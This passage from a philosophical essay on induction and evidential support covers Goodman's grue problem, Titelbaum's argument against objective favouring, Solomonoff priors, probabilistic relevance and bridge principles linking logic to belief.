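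Entailment, by contrast, holds under every consistent exchange of predicates. "This is green and round" entails "This is green", and the entailment still holds if "grue" replaces "green" in both sentences. When people call entailment formal, they largely mean that it doesn't depend on subject matter. If Titelbaum's proof is right, support that falls short of entailment cannot be formal in the same way.

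### From the theorem to a dilemma about knowledge

A believer in objective favouring can simply give up the identical treatment of predicates. Perhaps green really is special and grue is not. Titelbaum's main argument is that nobody could find this out. It runs as follows:

1. Evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another when evidence and hypotheses are logically independent.
2. In some of these cases, people can tell that it does.
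3. They can tell this only if they can tell which properties are special, or something equivalent.
4. Which properties are special is an empirical matter, and our evidence does not entail the answer.
5. So to tell which properties are special, people must already be able to tell what evidence favours among logically independent hypotheses.
6. Steps 3 and 5 form a circle, so people can do neither.
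7. So nobody can ever tell what evidence favours in such cases, which contradicts steps 1 and 2 taken together.

The theorem supplies step 3 and also rules out one way to avoid the conclusion. Suppose Pedro has a procedure that works out the special properties from his evidence and then uses them to judge hypotheses. It may involve simplicity, explanation, trained judgement or anything else. As a whole, the procedure takes evidence and two hypotheses and returns a verdict, so the theorem applies to it. If its verdicts go beyond entailment, it must favour some properties before any evidence comes in, but Pedro wanted to get that preference from his evidence.

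Step 3 may look too strong, because people might recognise what evidence favours without a list of special properties, just as native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. Titelbaum allows for unconscious and informal procedures, so he could accept the comparison. But speakers partly make the grammar of their language, whereas our habits don't affect the colour of emeralds. We would still want to know why an inbuilt preference for green should be a good guide to emeralds.

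The premises are steps 1, 2 and 4, and an opponent of the argument can reject any of them. Someone who rejects step 4 holds that we can know *a priori*, without evidence from experience, which properties are special. "Grue" does seem absurd before any investigation, but Titelbaum doubts that we can generally identify special properties this way. "Bilaterally symmetrical" has a complicated definition in terms of left and right sides, yet scientists use it without hesitation. For centuries Aristotle's followers held that lifeless objects naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it, a distinction that now looks as gerrymandered as "grue". "Odourless" may once have seemed a basic property of things, but the chemicals that humans can smell have almost nothing else in common.

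Someone who rejects step 2 holds that evidence favours some hypotheses but that people can never tell which. Titelbaum calls this *hard externalism*. He objects that Copernicus's followers could tell, at some point, that the evidence favoured a Sun-centred system, although they were badly mistaken about the basic properties of heavenly bodies. He also imagines Roxy, a chemist in Lavoisier's time whose evidence is evenly balanced between the oxygen and phlogiston theories of burning. Oxygen is a natural kind, so the hard externalist counts Roxy as justified in expecting each experiment to turn out as the oxygen theory predicts. Without carrying out any experiments, Roxy imagines many of them, notes that the theory would predict every result correctly and concludes that it is true.

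Titelbaum himself rejects step 1. He holds that where entailment doesn't settle the matter, evidence favours one hypothesis over another only relative to something about the person, such as a prior or a native language. Much remains objective once a prior is given, as in Fitelson's models, but two people with the same evidence may rationally reach different conclusions. His Copernican example also raises a problem for this view, because an astronomer with unusual enough starting assumptions could truly say that, for him, the same observations favoured Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. If we think this astronomer would be missing something about the evidence itself, we have a reason to reconsider the other responses to the argument.

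### Natural properties

The usual answer to Goodman comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a minority of properties are *natural*. These properties mark real similarities between things and appear in the laws of nature, and physicists aim to list them. Green may not be perfectly natural, but it is far more natural than grue. If this difference exists independently of us, evidence can favour one hypothesis over another because of it, whatever humans judge.

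This may be true, but it doesn't tell us how to recognise natural properties. Lewis also thought that, other things being equal, words tend to refer to natural properties, which philosophers call *reference magnetism*. Perhaps, then, we can trust the words we already have. Titelbaum answers that a chemist of Lavoisier's day could seriously wonder whether "phlogiston" or "oxygen" picked out something real, and the older word, "phlogiston", turned out to be the wrong one. The chemist had to find out which theory the evidence favoured, but on Lewis's picture he could do that only if he already knew which properties were natural.

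Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, discusses Shamik Dasgupta's challenge to explain why natural properties should matter to us. Dasgupta invents "shmatural" properties, which are related to natural ones as grue is to green. People could prize theories stated in shmatural terms as we prize theories stated in natural ones, and he asks what makes our preference better than theirs. Sider, who defends natural properties, thinks that a proper understanding of objectivity answers the challenge. Even if he is right, Titelbaum's question is different, because a distinction can be objective even if we have no way to detect it.

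### Explanation and random sampling

In *A defense of objectivism about evidential support*, Hedden (2015) argues for *objectivism about support*, which Titelbaum gives up. On this view, how far evidence supports a hypothesis does not vary with anyone's language, values or habits of thought. Hedden bases support on how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence.

He first argues that Titelbaum's proof shows less than it seems to. A support relation that does not treat all predicates alike need not favour some individual predicates over others, because support may depend on how the predicates in the evidence and the hypothesis combine. Chocolate goes better with strawberries than with salmon, but this doesn't make strawberries the better ingredient, since salmon goes better with greens. This is a fair correction to talk of "special properties". But it leaves the argument about knowledge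 mostly intact, because we would still have to know which combinations go well together, and Titelbaum's phrase "or something equivalent" seems to cover that.

Hedden's positive proposal builds on *stability*, an explanatory virtue that Roger White defends in *Explanation as a Guide to Induction* (2005). An explanation is stable if the thing it explains would still have happened had circumstances been slightly different. Suppose that all emeralds are green. If we had dug elsewhere, the emeralds we found would still have been green. Now suppose instead that the emeralds we have examined are green and all the others are blue. If we had dug elsewhere, we would have found some blue ones, so it is a fluke that we have seen only green ones. The first hypothesis therefore explains our evidence better. Hedden adds that this does not depend on which words we take as basic, since examining a green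 emerald doesn't change its colour however we define "green".

A defender of "grue" could dispute the facts about what would have happened. Perhaps an unexamined emerald would have stayed *grue* if we had examined it, and so would have turned out green. Most of us find that incredible, but our reasons depend on what we already believe about gems. Hedden also considers a harder case. A thing is "grue+" if it is green and first observed before 2500, or blue and not first observed before then. Suppose the emeralds nobody reaches before 2500 are all on distant planets. Then even if we dug in different places this century, we would still find only green emeralds, so "all emeralds are grue+" explains our evidence almost as stably as "all emeralds are green".

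Hedden replies that it is still slightly less stable, and that people in the late twenty-fifth century will have good reason to prefer "green", which gives us reason to prefer it now. For the most extreme cases, such as emeralds in parts of the universe that nothing from here can ever reach, he is willing to fall back on natural properties, which he suggests we can identify a priori. His objectivism therefore relies on the response that Titelbaum finds least believable, at least where explanation doesn't settle which hypothesis to prefer.

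Neth's *Random Emeralds* reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary emeralds more mathematically. It assumes that we sample emeralds at random and that their colour tells us nothing about when we will see them, so every order in which a given number of green and blue emeralds could turn up is equally probable. "All emeralds are grue" allows only one of these orders, with all the green ones first. If we will see ten emeralds and grue things switch from green to blue after the fifth, there are 252 possible orders of five green and five blue emeralds, so the hypothesis has a prior probability of at most 1/252. If we will see fifty emeralds and the switch still comes after the fifth, the limit is below one in two million. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because green emeralds can turn up in only one order if there are no blue ones.

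The argument depends on the number of emeralds. With two, the limit is 1/2, and the "grue" row of the table is well within it, since it gives "first green, second not" a probability of 1/3. A defender of "grue" can also try to reverse the argument by assuming that all orders of grue and bleen emeralds are equally probable. For two emeralds, this means that "both green" and "both blue" must be equally probable. But random sampling is compatible with thinking that the emeralds are probably blue, so Neth concludes that the two arguments are not equally good. The difference depends on the assumption that colour is independent of the time of observation. This assumption is a very plausible belief about emeralds rather than a rule of logic. Neth admits that the rules of probability do not require it and that there may be no objective ground for it.

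### Norton's local facts

Norton draws a more radical lesson from the need for such beliefs. He denies that any rule of induction is valid everywhere. In his view, some fact about the subject matter licenses each inductive inference. For example, because gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, we can infer from some green emeralds that all emeralds are green. No corresponding fact holds for grue, so we cannot infer from some grue emeralds that all emeralds are grue, although the inference has the same form.

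In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, Norton discusses a real example, Marie Curie's generalisation about the shape of radium chloride crystals, which she compared to the elongated needles of barium chloride. A sample of crystals has countless properties, and she generalised only a few of them. Norton argues that no formal rule could pick out her choices and all the other good ones that scientists make. She relied on chemistry, which had already shown what kind of property crystals of one substance tend to share.

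A critic might rewrite our knowledge of gems in terms of "grue" as well, so that gems of one type generally share grue-like colours. Norton replies that if the rewriting stops somewhere, facts outside it will distinguish the two descriptions, and if it covers the whole of science, there is no longer any reason to think that they describe different worlds. Suppose, setting gravity aside as Norton does, that at time t every length doubles, every process takes twice as long and every mass halves. Emeralds that reflected green light at 550 terahertz now reflect infrared light at 275. But eyes, clocks and prisms have changed too, so nobody can detect any difference, and Norton thinks that we have only redescribed the same world in different units. An account of induction that favoured one description would therefore probably be choosing between two descriptions of the same world.

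Norton's reply is a good answer to someone who rewrites everything. Someone who expects emeralds to *look* blue after t is making a different prediction from ours, and has to explain why emeralds should behave unlike other gems. The reply shows how existing knowledge can settle the matter, but not how we got that knowledge. Norton says our knowledge of gems comes from further inductions in gemology and chemistry, each of which needs facts of its own. Titelbaum's circle is then a threat again. If people who begin with different assumptions always reach the same verdicts from the same evidence, then by his theorem their method must already favour some properties over others. If they don't, what the evidence favours depends on their starting assumptions.

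Even so, on Norton's view support can be objective without being logical, because it depends on contingent facts but not on opinion. Carnap wanted it to be independent of both. For Norton, whether green emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green depends on what gems are like. If gems of one type came in random colours, the same observations would give much less support, however convincing people found them.

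The difference from Carnap shrinks if we list the facts about gems among the background assumptions. If all emeralds share one colour, the fact that one is green *entails* that the rest are green. If emeralds generally share one colour, it makes it probable that the rest are green. We can use logic and mathematics to work out what follows from the assumption, as we can for Maher's coin, but not to find out whether the assumption is true.

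### A universal prior?

Solomonoff's prior, which favours sequences with short descriptions, is the most ambitious attempt to do without such assumptions. It covers any evidence that we can code as a string of 0s and 1s, and it replaces the vague advice to prefer simple hypotheses with an exact rule. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the definition. Choose a *universal Turing machine* U, an idealised computer that can run any program. For a string b, find the programs that make U print something beginning with b, and leave out any program that merely adds unnecessary bits to the end of another. Then

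prior of b = the sum of 2^(−length) over these programs

where length is the number of bits in the program. (The priors may add up to less than 1, so a further step is needed to turn them into ordinary probabilities.)

Suppose we have seen ten 0s, and on some machine the shortest program for endless 0s has 20 bits, while the shortest program for ten 0s followed by endless 1s has 35. Counting only these two programs, the first pattern gets 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the second. But we could design another machine that reverses these lengths. Neth calls such machines "gruesome". They can run the same computations, but the operation that switches from 0 to 1 after ten steps is built in, just as "grue" is basic for Goodman's imaginary speaker. If we use a gruesome machine to set the weights, the next digit will probably be a 1.

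Defenders of the method reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Any machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so the lengths of a string's shortest programs on two machines differ by at most a constant, however long the string. Every Solomonoff prior therefore gives some weight to any hypothesis that another gives weight to, and the predictions of any two will almost certainly converge. The reply is correct about the long run. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter defend the method in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), but concede that for a short string we can always choose a machine that predicts any continuation we like.

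Rathmanner and Hutter suggest making the string long by putting existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, at the front. That helps with any machine chosen beforehand. But all of science is still a finite string, so there are machines on which the most probable continuation is grue-like. We could ban machines that need a long translation program on some standard machine, but, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, we would then have to choose the standard machine.

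A second problem makes convergence harder to rely on. No program can calculate Solomonoff's priors, so anyone using them needs an approximation. An argument that Hilary Putnam published against Carnap in 1963 shows that every computable prior fails to learn some computable pattern. Given any such prior, a computer can build a string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, always choosing a digit that the prior makes no more probable than the other. The string follows a definite rule, yet the prior never gives its next digit a probability above 1/2. If the prior gives all strings of the same length equal probability, as Carnap's equal weights for state descriptions do, its predictions are always 1/2, and it can never learn even an endless row of 0s.

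Different computable priors can miss different patterns. When one prior rules out something that another allows, they may never agree, and further evidence may even drive them as far apart as possible. Neth therefore sees a dilemma in which people must choose between priors that are sure to converge and priors that they can use. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, also judges the search for a universal prior unsuccessful. He adds that even the uncomputable version assumes that the sequence under study follows a computable pattern, possibly with an element of chance, and that this assumption is hard to justify for nature as a whole.

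The choice of machine matters even more for theories of action. AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a prior of this kind, has no comparable guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes machines on which AIXI behaves disastrously. An agent with a bad enough prior may never try the actions that would correct its mistake.

According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found a universal machine he considered objective, but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought a subjective element was desirable and necessary, and did not regard the choice of machine as a defect.

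## When does a claim give no reason to believe another?

If every prior contains an element of choice, then the verdict that evidence gives *no* reason to believe something may depend on that choice too. A little algebra shows exactly when it does. Call the evidence e and the hypothesis h. There are four possibilities, and a prior gives each of them a probability:

| | h is true | h is false |
|---|---|---|
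| e is true | a | b |
| e is false | c | d |

The four numbers add up to 1. Before we learn whether e is true, the probability of h is a + c. Once we learn that e is true, only the top row remains, and the probability of h becomes a/(a + b). So e supports h when

a/(a + b) > a + c

Multiplying both sides by a + b gives a > a² + ab + ac + bc. The terms a² + ab + ac equal a(a + b + c), which is a(1 − d), or a − ad. The condition is therefore a > a − ad + bc, which simplifies to

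ad > bc

Evidence e gives no reason to believe h whenever ad is not greater than bc. If ad equals bc, e is irrelevant to h. If ad is less than bc, e makes h less probable and so counts against it. Hájek and Joyce call this "counter-support" in *Confirmation*.

Exchanging e and h in the formula only exchanges b and c, so if e supports h, h also supports e. Replacing e with its denial swaps the rows of the table and reverses the result, so if e supports h, the denial of e must count against h, if only slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates this with a case from Robyn Dawes. A psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as a sign that the father is guilty, but would also have taken the absence of a report as a sign of guilt, because violence may have frightened the child into silence. No coherent prior allows both the report and its absence to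 raise the probability of guilt.

### Three verdicts on the same two claims

As the two emeralds showed, coherence allows any verdict when e and h are logically independent. Each of these priors obeys the rules of probability and gives every possibility some chance:

| a, b, c, d | ad | bc | P(h) | P(h given e) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.8 | e supports h |
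| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.2 | e counts against h |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.5 | e is irrelevant to h |

A claim e can give reason to believe another claim h, reason to doubt it, or neither. Suppose that e is "Company A's revenue rose last year" and h is "Company B's revenue rose last year", and that both companies work in the same industry. If companies in that industry mostly do well or badly together, e is a reason to believe h. If the two companies compete for a fixed number of customers, e is a reason to doubt h. If they sell to unrelated markets, e may give no reason either way.

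The prior for companies that compete also shows that a reason to believe a claim need not be a reason to believe what follows from it. On that prior, learning that A's revenue rose increases the probability of "both companies' revenue rose" from 0.1 to 0.2. That claim entails "B's revenue rose", yet the probability of "B's revenue rose" falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

### What every regular prior agrees on

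When logic rules out one of the four possibilities, priors no longer differ on whether one claim supports the other. A regular prior assigns zero probability only to logical impossibilities, so an empty cell in the table always reflects a logical relation between the claims. The results below hold for any two *contingent* claims, meaning claims that could be either true or false.

| Logical relation | Empty cell | Verdict on every regular prior | Example with a die |
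|---|---|---|---|
| e entails h | b | e supports h | "Six" supports "even" |
| h entails e | c | e supports h | "Even" supports "six" |
| e and h cannot both be true | a | e counts against h | "Two" counts against "six" |
| e and h cannot both be false | d | e counts against h | "Above two" counts against "below five" |

If e entails h, then b is zero, and so is bc. Since e could be true, a is above zero, and since h could be false, d is too. So ad is greater than bc. The proofs for the other rows work the same way. A fair die illustrates the last row, which may look surprising. The probability of "below five" is 2/3, and it falls to 1/2 once we know that the number is above two.

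If logic leaves all four possibilities open, regular priors can differ as they did for the two companies, so no two contingent claims are irrelevant to each other on *every* regular prior. Irrelevance is guaranteed only when one of the claims is trivial. "It is Tuesday or it isn't" is certain from the start, so nothing can make it more probable, and learning it tells us nothing about anything else. Similarly, an impossible hypothesis has probability zero whatever we learn. *A Decision Procedure for Probability Calculus with Applications* (Fitelson 2008) describes a mechanical method for settling questions in the probability calculus, so a computer can check results of this kind.

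Logic alone does not establish that a page about baking bread gives no reason to believe anything about the distance to the Moon. We also need assumptions about bread and the Moon, which fits Titelbaum's theorem about favouring. Those assumptions are easy to supply, and the page's irrelevance still doesn't depend on a reader noticing it.

These results require regular priors. Miller (2018), in *Independence (Probabilistic) and Independence (Logical)*, gives an example in which they fail. Suppose someone picks a number at random from 0 to 1, inclusive. "The number is exactly 1" entails "The number is above 0". But the standard prior gives the first claim a probability of 0 and the second a probability of 1, so the first cannot raise the probability of the second. With so many possible numbers, no prior can give each of them a probability above zero, as regularity requires.

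Miller explains why we can't treat claims as irrelevant to each other whenever they are logically independent. When three coins are tossed, "The first two landed heads" and "The last two landed heads" are logically independent, because either can be true or false whether or not the other is true. If the coins are fair and the tosses unconnected, the probability that the last two landed heads is 1/4. Given that the first two did, it rises to 1/2, because the claims share the middle coin.

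Miller and Karl Popper published a general proof in 1987. Take any three claims x, y and z for which all eight combinations of true and false are possible. "x and z" is logically independent of y, so the proposed rule gives

P(x and y and z) = P(x) × P(y) × P(z)

But "x and y" is also logically independent of "y and z", so the rule gives

P(x and y and z) = P(x) × P(y) × P(y) × P(z)

Both equations can hold only if y is certain or one of the three claims has probability zero. Anyone unsure about all three must therefore treat some logically independent claims as relevant to each other.

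### How an assumption creates a reason

An added assumption can turn an irrelevant premise into evidence. Take the claims "The last train left on time" and "A lamp is burning in the stationmaster's window". If each of the four combinations of truth and falsity has a prior probability of 1/4, the lamp is irrelevant to the train. Now add the assumption "If the train left on time, the lamp is burning". This rules out the case where the train left on time and the lamp is not burning, and the other three cases get 1/3 each. The probability that the train left on time is now 1/3, and learning that the lamp is burning raises it to 1/2.

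If two contingent claims, h and e, are consistent with each other, we can make e support h by assuming "if h, then e". The physicist Pierre Duhem noticed that this creates a problem for science. Theories in physics seldom predict observations without further assumptions, so it seems that anyone could make any observation support a favourite theory by choosing the right assumptions.

The arithmetic shows why the trick fails. Before we made the assumption, the probability that the train left on time was 1/2. The assumption lowered it to 1/3 by removing a case in which the train was on time, and the lamp brought it back to 1/2. Whatever the prior, making the assumption and then learning e leaves us where learning e alone would have, because e already entails "if h, then e". The lamp is real evidence for people who have watched the stationmaster signal punctual trains for years, because their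 prior already gives little probability to "on time but no lamp".

Duhem studied the historical dispute over whether light consists of waves or particles. Wave theorists derived a long list of facts from their theory, including the way light spreads around obstacles. Many particle theorists altered other assumptions until their own theory gave the same results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on confirmation explains that these changes were still clearly repairs to weaknesses in the particle theory, not successes for it.

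Assumptions can also turn evidence for a claim into evidence against it. Seeing a white swan normally supports the claim that all swans are white. But in an example of Maher's, we know that if there are any swans, at least one is black. Seeing a white swan then proves that there are swans, and therefore that not all are white.

*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze, 2022) discusses a more everyday case from Roger White. A fuel gauge that reads "Full" supports the conclusion that the tank is full. If we know that the gauge is stuck on "Full", the reading supports nothing, and if we know that someone has switched the wires, it suggests that the tank is empty. White infers that the reading supports no conclusion by itself. But once we describe our background evidence fully enough, he thinks it makes little sense to suppose that all this information could have supported a different conclusion.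 He is clearly right about the stuck gauge, because a gauge that always reads "Full" was certain to read "Full" this time, which makes the reading as uninformative as "It is Tuesday or it isn't". It is less clear that background *evidence* always settles what a claim supports, because evidence may still leave a choice of prior.

### The likelihood test

People often agree about what we should expect to see if a hypothesis is true, even when they disagree about how probable it is, so another test for support, based on these expectations, is useful. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Tokhadze relies on a theorem that e supports h exactly when e is more probable if h is true than if h is false. In terms of the four cells, this means a/(a + c) > b/(b + d), which again simplifies to ad > bc.

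Suppose that a die is either fair or a trick die that lands only on 1 or 2, equally often. Someone rolls it out of sight and truthfully reports that the number is even. A fair die lands on 2, 4 or 6 half the time. The trick die lands on 2 half the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(fair | even) / P(trick | even) = [P(fair) / P(trick)] × [(1/2) / (1/2)] = P(fair) / P(trick)

The report therefore favours neither hypothesis. Someone who was 99% sure that the die was fair should still be 99% sure, and so should someone who was 99% sure that it was the trick die. Either of them would be mistaken to feel vindicated by the even number, however many people shared the feeling. But a report of 2 would favour the trick die by three to one, because it has a probability of 1/2 with the trick die and 1/6 with a fair one. A report of 4 would rule the trick die out.

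Here, evidence "favours" whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, a rule known as the *law of likelihood*. Carnap's sense of the word also took account of the hypotheses' prior probabilities. An even roll could still support both hypotheses if it ruled out a die that lands only on odd numbers, just as green emeralds support both "all green" and "all grue".

The same test helps with Hempel's raven puzzle. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "Everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green apple fits the second sentence, so it seems to support the first, even though apples seem irrelevant to the colour of ravens. Suppose there are a million objects, of which 100 are ravens, 300,000 are black things that aren't ravens and 699,900 are neither black nor ravens. Either all the ravens are black or ten of them are white.

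- If we pick one of the million objects at random, the probability of getting something that is neither black nor a raven is 0.6999 on both hypotheses. A green apple gives no reason at all to believe that all ravens are black.
- If we pick at random from the things that aren't black, we are certain to get something other than a raven if all ravens are black. Otherwise the probability is 699,900/699,910, or about 0.999986. The apple now supports the hypothesis by a minute amount, because we might have found a white raven.
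- If we pick a raven at random, it is certain to be black if all ravens are, and has a 0.9 probability of being black otherwise. Finding that it is black is much stronger evidence.

So whether the apple is relevant depends on how we came across it. When people call something irrelevant, they may also mean that it gives some support, but too little to bother with.

The test has a weakness when it compares h with everything else that might be true. Suppose a die either is fair, always lands on an even number, or always lands on an odd one. Ann and Ben both give "fair" a probability of 1/2. Ann gives "always even" 0.4 and "always odd" 0.1, while Ben does the reverse. If the die isn't fair, Ann expects an even number with probability 0.8, and Ben with probability 0.2. An even roll therefore lowers Ann's probability that the die is fair to about 0.38 and raises Ben's to about 0.71. They disagree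 about whether the roll supports "fair", even though they agree on how the die would behave under each of the three hypotheses.

Tokhadze defends a principle called *Relational Objectivity*, according to which two equally informed, rational people cannot differ in this way. The principle is convincing when there are two definite hypotheses, such as the fair die and the trick die. To apply it to Ann and Ben, we would have to show that at least one of them has divided the remaining probability irrationally, which brings back the problem of finding the right prior.

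### Does entailment always give a reason?

Under every regular prior, a contingent claim supports any contingent claim it entails. Without the restriction to contingent claims, entailment behaves oddly, because a contradiction entails everything. By the usual definition, one claim entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false, and a contradiction can never be true. There is also a direct argument. Suppose that the Moon is round and is not round. Then it is round, so either it is round or it is made of cheese. But it is not round, so it is made of cheese.

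Nobody would take a contradiction as a reason to believe an unrelated claim, even though a contradiction entails every claim in classical logic. In standard probability theory, the probability of a claim given a contradiction is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Popper's version of the theory, as Miller explains, gives every claim a probability of 1 given a contradiction, so it has the same odd result as classical logic.

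*Relevance logicians* blame the usual definition of entailment. They hold that premises must have something to do with a conclusion to entail it. In their standard systems for simple sentences, premise and conclusion must share at least one basic component, so a contradiction about roundness entails nothing about cheese. To get this result, they have to reject a step of the argument above, usually the move from "A or B" and "not A" to "B".

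Rejecting this inference is a serious drawback, because we use it all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, someone knows that Ann is at the museum or at a concert, learns that she isn't at the museum, and concludes that she is at the concert. A relevance logician can reply that the inference is safe as long as our information is consistent, which it normally is. J.C. Beall and Greg Restall avoid choosing between classical and relevance logic. On their view, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true, and "case" has several legitimate meanings. The cases of classical logic are complete and consistent, while those of relevance logic are "situations", which can be incomplete or inconsistent.

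Relevance logic is an account of entailment and doesn't explain when one claim gives a reason to believe another. Shared content is neither sufficient nor necessary for that. "The Moon is round" and "The Moon is 384,000 kilometres away" have the same subject, but the first gives no obvious reason to believe the second. A description of spots on a telescope image may share no scientific vocabulary with Newton's law of gravitation, yet astronomers rightly treated such observations as evidence for the law.

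### Harman's gap

In the 1980s, Gilbert Harman offered an explanation that doesn't require changing classical logic. He argued that logic is about what follows from what, while a theory of reasoning is about how people should change their beliefs. On this view, a contradiction does entail everything, but someone who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs should give up one of them, not start believing that the moon is made of cheese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normative Status of Logic*, Florian Steinberger drew on this distinction in 2016 to criticise an influential argument for logics in which contradictions do not entail everything. He said the argument relied on a mistaken view of how logic guides reasoning.

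The separation leaves a gap between logic and belief. An obvious way to close it is the rule that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs entail, but the rule faces several objections:

- If my beliefs entail something absurd, I should usually drop one of them.
- "I am wearing blue socks" entails "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly" and endless other claims that nobody has a reason to think about.
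- The axioms of arithmetic may entail a claim whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. No human being could be at fault for not believing it.
- A careful author believes every statement in her book, but also believes, from experience, that at least one of them is wrong. She seems reasonable, even though her beliefs cannot all be true.

John Broome added that every claim entails itself, so the rule would oblige people to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they formed the belief. Similarly, a contingent claim supports itself on every regular prior, since its probability given itself is 1. This is harmless if support is only a relation between claims, because it then describes only what would become more probable if the first claim were true. Support gives a person a reason to believe the second claim only if the person also has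 some ground for accepting the first.

### Bridge principles

John MacFarlane called a rule that links logic to belief a *bridge principle*. It says that if certain premises entail a conclusion, then people ought to, have reason to, or may take certain attitudes to them. Hartry Field's version is roughly that people ought not to believe the premises of a valid argument while failing to believe its conclusion. If the conclusion is absurd, people can comply by giving up a premise. If the principle is limited to conclusions that someone has a reason to consider, it doesn't require people to believe every trivial consequence of their beliefs.

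The author's case is easier to handle with degrees of confidence than with plain belief. To be coherent, our doubt about a conclusion must not exceed the sum of our doubts about the premises. If I am 99% sure of each of two statements, I must be at least 98% sure that both are true. With 300 statements, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the rule sets no useful limit. If errors in different statements are unconnected, an author who is 99% sure of each should be only about 5% sure that the whole book is correct.

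*Three ways in which logic might be normative* (Steinberger 2018) separates ideal standards for judging beliefs from advice that people can follow and from grounds for blaming them. Someone who believes the axioms but not the arithmetical claim with the enormous proof falls short of an ideal, but has ignored no advice they could have followed and deserves no blame. This fits the difference between what evidence supports and what is reasonable from a person's standpoint. Harman was mainly interested in advice, so his objections leave room for an ideal that doesn't depend on what anyone can work out.

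Philosophers have not agreed on which bridge principle is right. *Bridge Principles and Epistemic Norms* tries to derive them from rules for belief that we already have reason to accept. Martin, in *The Epistemology of Logic* (2025), says that how far logic should guide reasoning is still debated.

Like entailment, weaker support needs a principle that connects it to what people have reason to believe. Carnap proposed that the degree of confirmation determines how confident someone should be in a hypothesis if they know the evidence and nothing else. In *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, Fitelson doubts that the idea of knowing only the evidence makes sense, since Carnap also held that anyone who knows a claim, and knows what it entails, knows the consequences too. Fitelson instead proposes that we can know that evidence supports a hypothesis if we know the evidence, know that it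 raises the hypothesis's probability in a certain model, and know that the model correctly describes the process that produced the evidence. This principle does not specify how confident we should be in the hypothesis.

Someone who knows that a playing card is the ace of spades can conclude that it is a spade, however the dealer chose it. But if someone knows only that a card is a ten or a jack, whether that is a reason to believe it is a face card depends on how the dealer chose it. If the dealer drew it at random from a full pack, the information raises the probability of a face card from 3/13 to 1/2. If the dealer removed the jacks beforehand, the card must be a ten, so it cannot be a face card.

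## Would there be reasons to believe if nobody recognised them?

Bridge principles are about what people ought to believe or have reason to believe, but probability calculations are not. Imagine a town whose records show that harvests failed in 2 of the 10 years when a bright comet appeared and in 20 of the other 100 years, so the rate was one in five with or without a comet. But everyone remembers the two bad comet years and nobody has calculated the rates, so the whole town takes a comet as a sign that the harvest will fail.

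If we take our probabilities from the records, a comet does not support the prediction of a failed harvest, whatever the townspeople believe. The claim that a comet gives them no *reason* to expect a failure goes further. It is *normative*, because it concerns what people ought to think and not only what is probable. Philosophers who agree about the records can still disagree about what, if anything, makes a normative claim true.

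In *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (online 2020), Sharon Street gives the example that every tiger people have met so far has eaten meat, which seems to be a reason to believe that the next one will too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout on Street's paper, separates the claim that this fact about past tigers makes it more likely that the next one eats meat from the claim that the fact is therefore a reason to believe it will. The handout adds that a reason has to be a reason *for* someone. A man's fingerprints on a murder weapon make it more likely that he is the murderer, but they give Vladimir Putin, who has never heard of him or the victim, no reason to believe it.

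Even someone who has the evidence may lack a reason to form a belief. Christopher Cowie makes this point in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015) using truths that nobody has any use for. Suppose a diner notices evidence about the number of peas on a stranger's plate, but doesn't care about the number and nothing depends on it. The evidence counts in favour of the *truth* of some claim about the peas, but Cowie knows of no good argument that it also counts in favour of *believing* the claim. Patrick Bondy takes a middle position, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. He holds that whether a belief is epistemically rational doesn't depend on anyone's goals, but whether a person ought to hold it depends on whether they have reason to seek the truth about that question.

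### Realism and Street's challenge

Realists about *epistemic reasons*, which are evidence-based reasons to believe something, hold that some of them exist regardless of anyone's attitudes. Ordinary cases make this view attractive. In Cowie's example, a passenger sees on the departure board that the train to London leaves at 8:25. The board seems to give the passenger a reason to believe this, even if they would much prefer a later train. T. M. Scanlon describes a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of a response, and he and Derek Parfit both thought that we cannot explain this relation in more basic terms. Parfit also pointed out that nobody could have a decisive reason to believe that there are no reasons. This doesn't prove that there are reasons, since a claim can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it.

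Street objects that evolution has shaped our judgements about reasons. If facts about reasons are independent of those judgements, evolution would have pushed us towards them only by a remarkable coincidence. Ancestors who expected the next tiger to eat meat survived more often than those who didn't, which explains why our expectations fit the behaviour of tigers. But this explanation includes no further fact that past tigers *ought* to guide our expectations, so realists who believe in such a fact have to explain how we came to know it. The challenge is much less serious for someone who thinks that being a reason to believe a claim just *is* making it more probable.

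Street also argues from the nature of belief. Imagine that Ben accepts that the lack of water on the Moon makes intelligent life there less likely, but thinks that only amusing considerations are reasons for or against believing in it. He announces that there is intelligent life on the Moon. Street thinks that Ben does not believe this at all, because believing something involves treating considerations that bear on its truth as reasons. If so, nobody can be badly wrong about whether such considerations are reasons for belief, since anyone who was wrong enough about this would no longer have beliefs. Street infers that whether they are reasons depends on the attitudes of believers.

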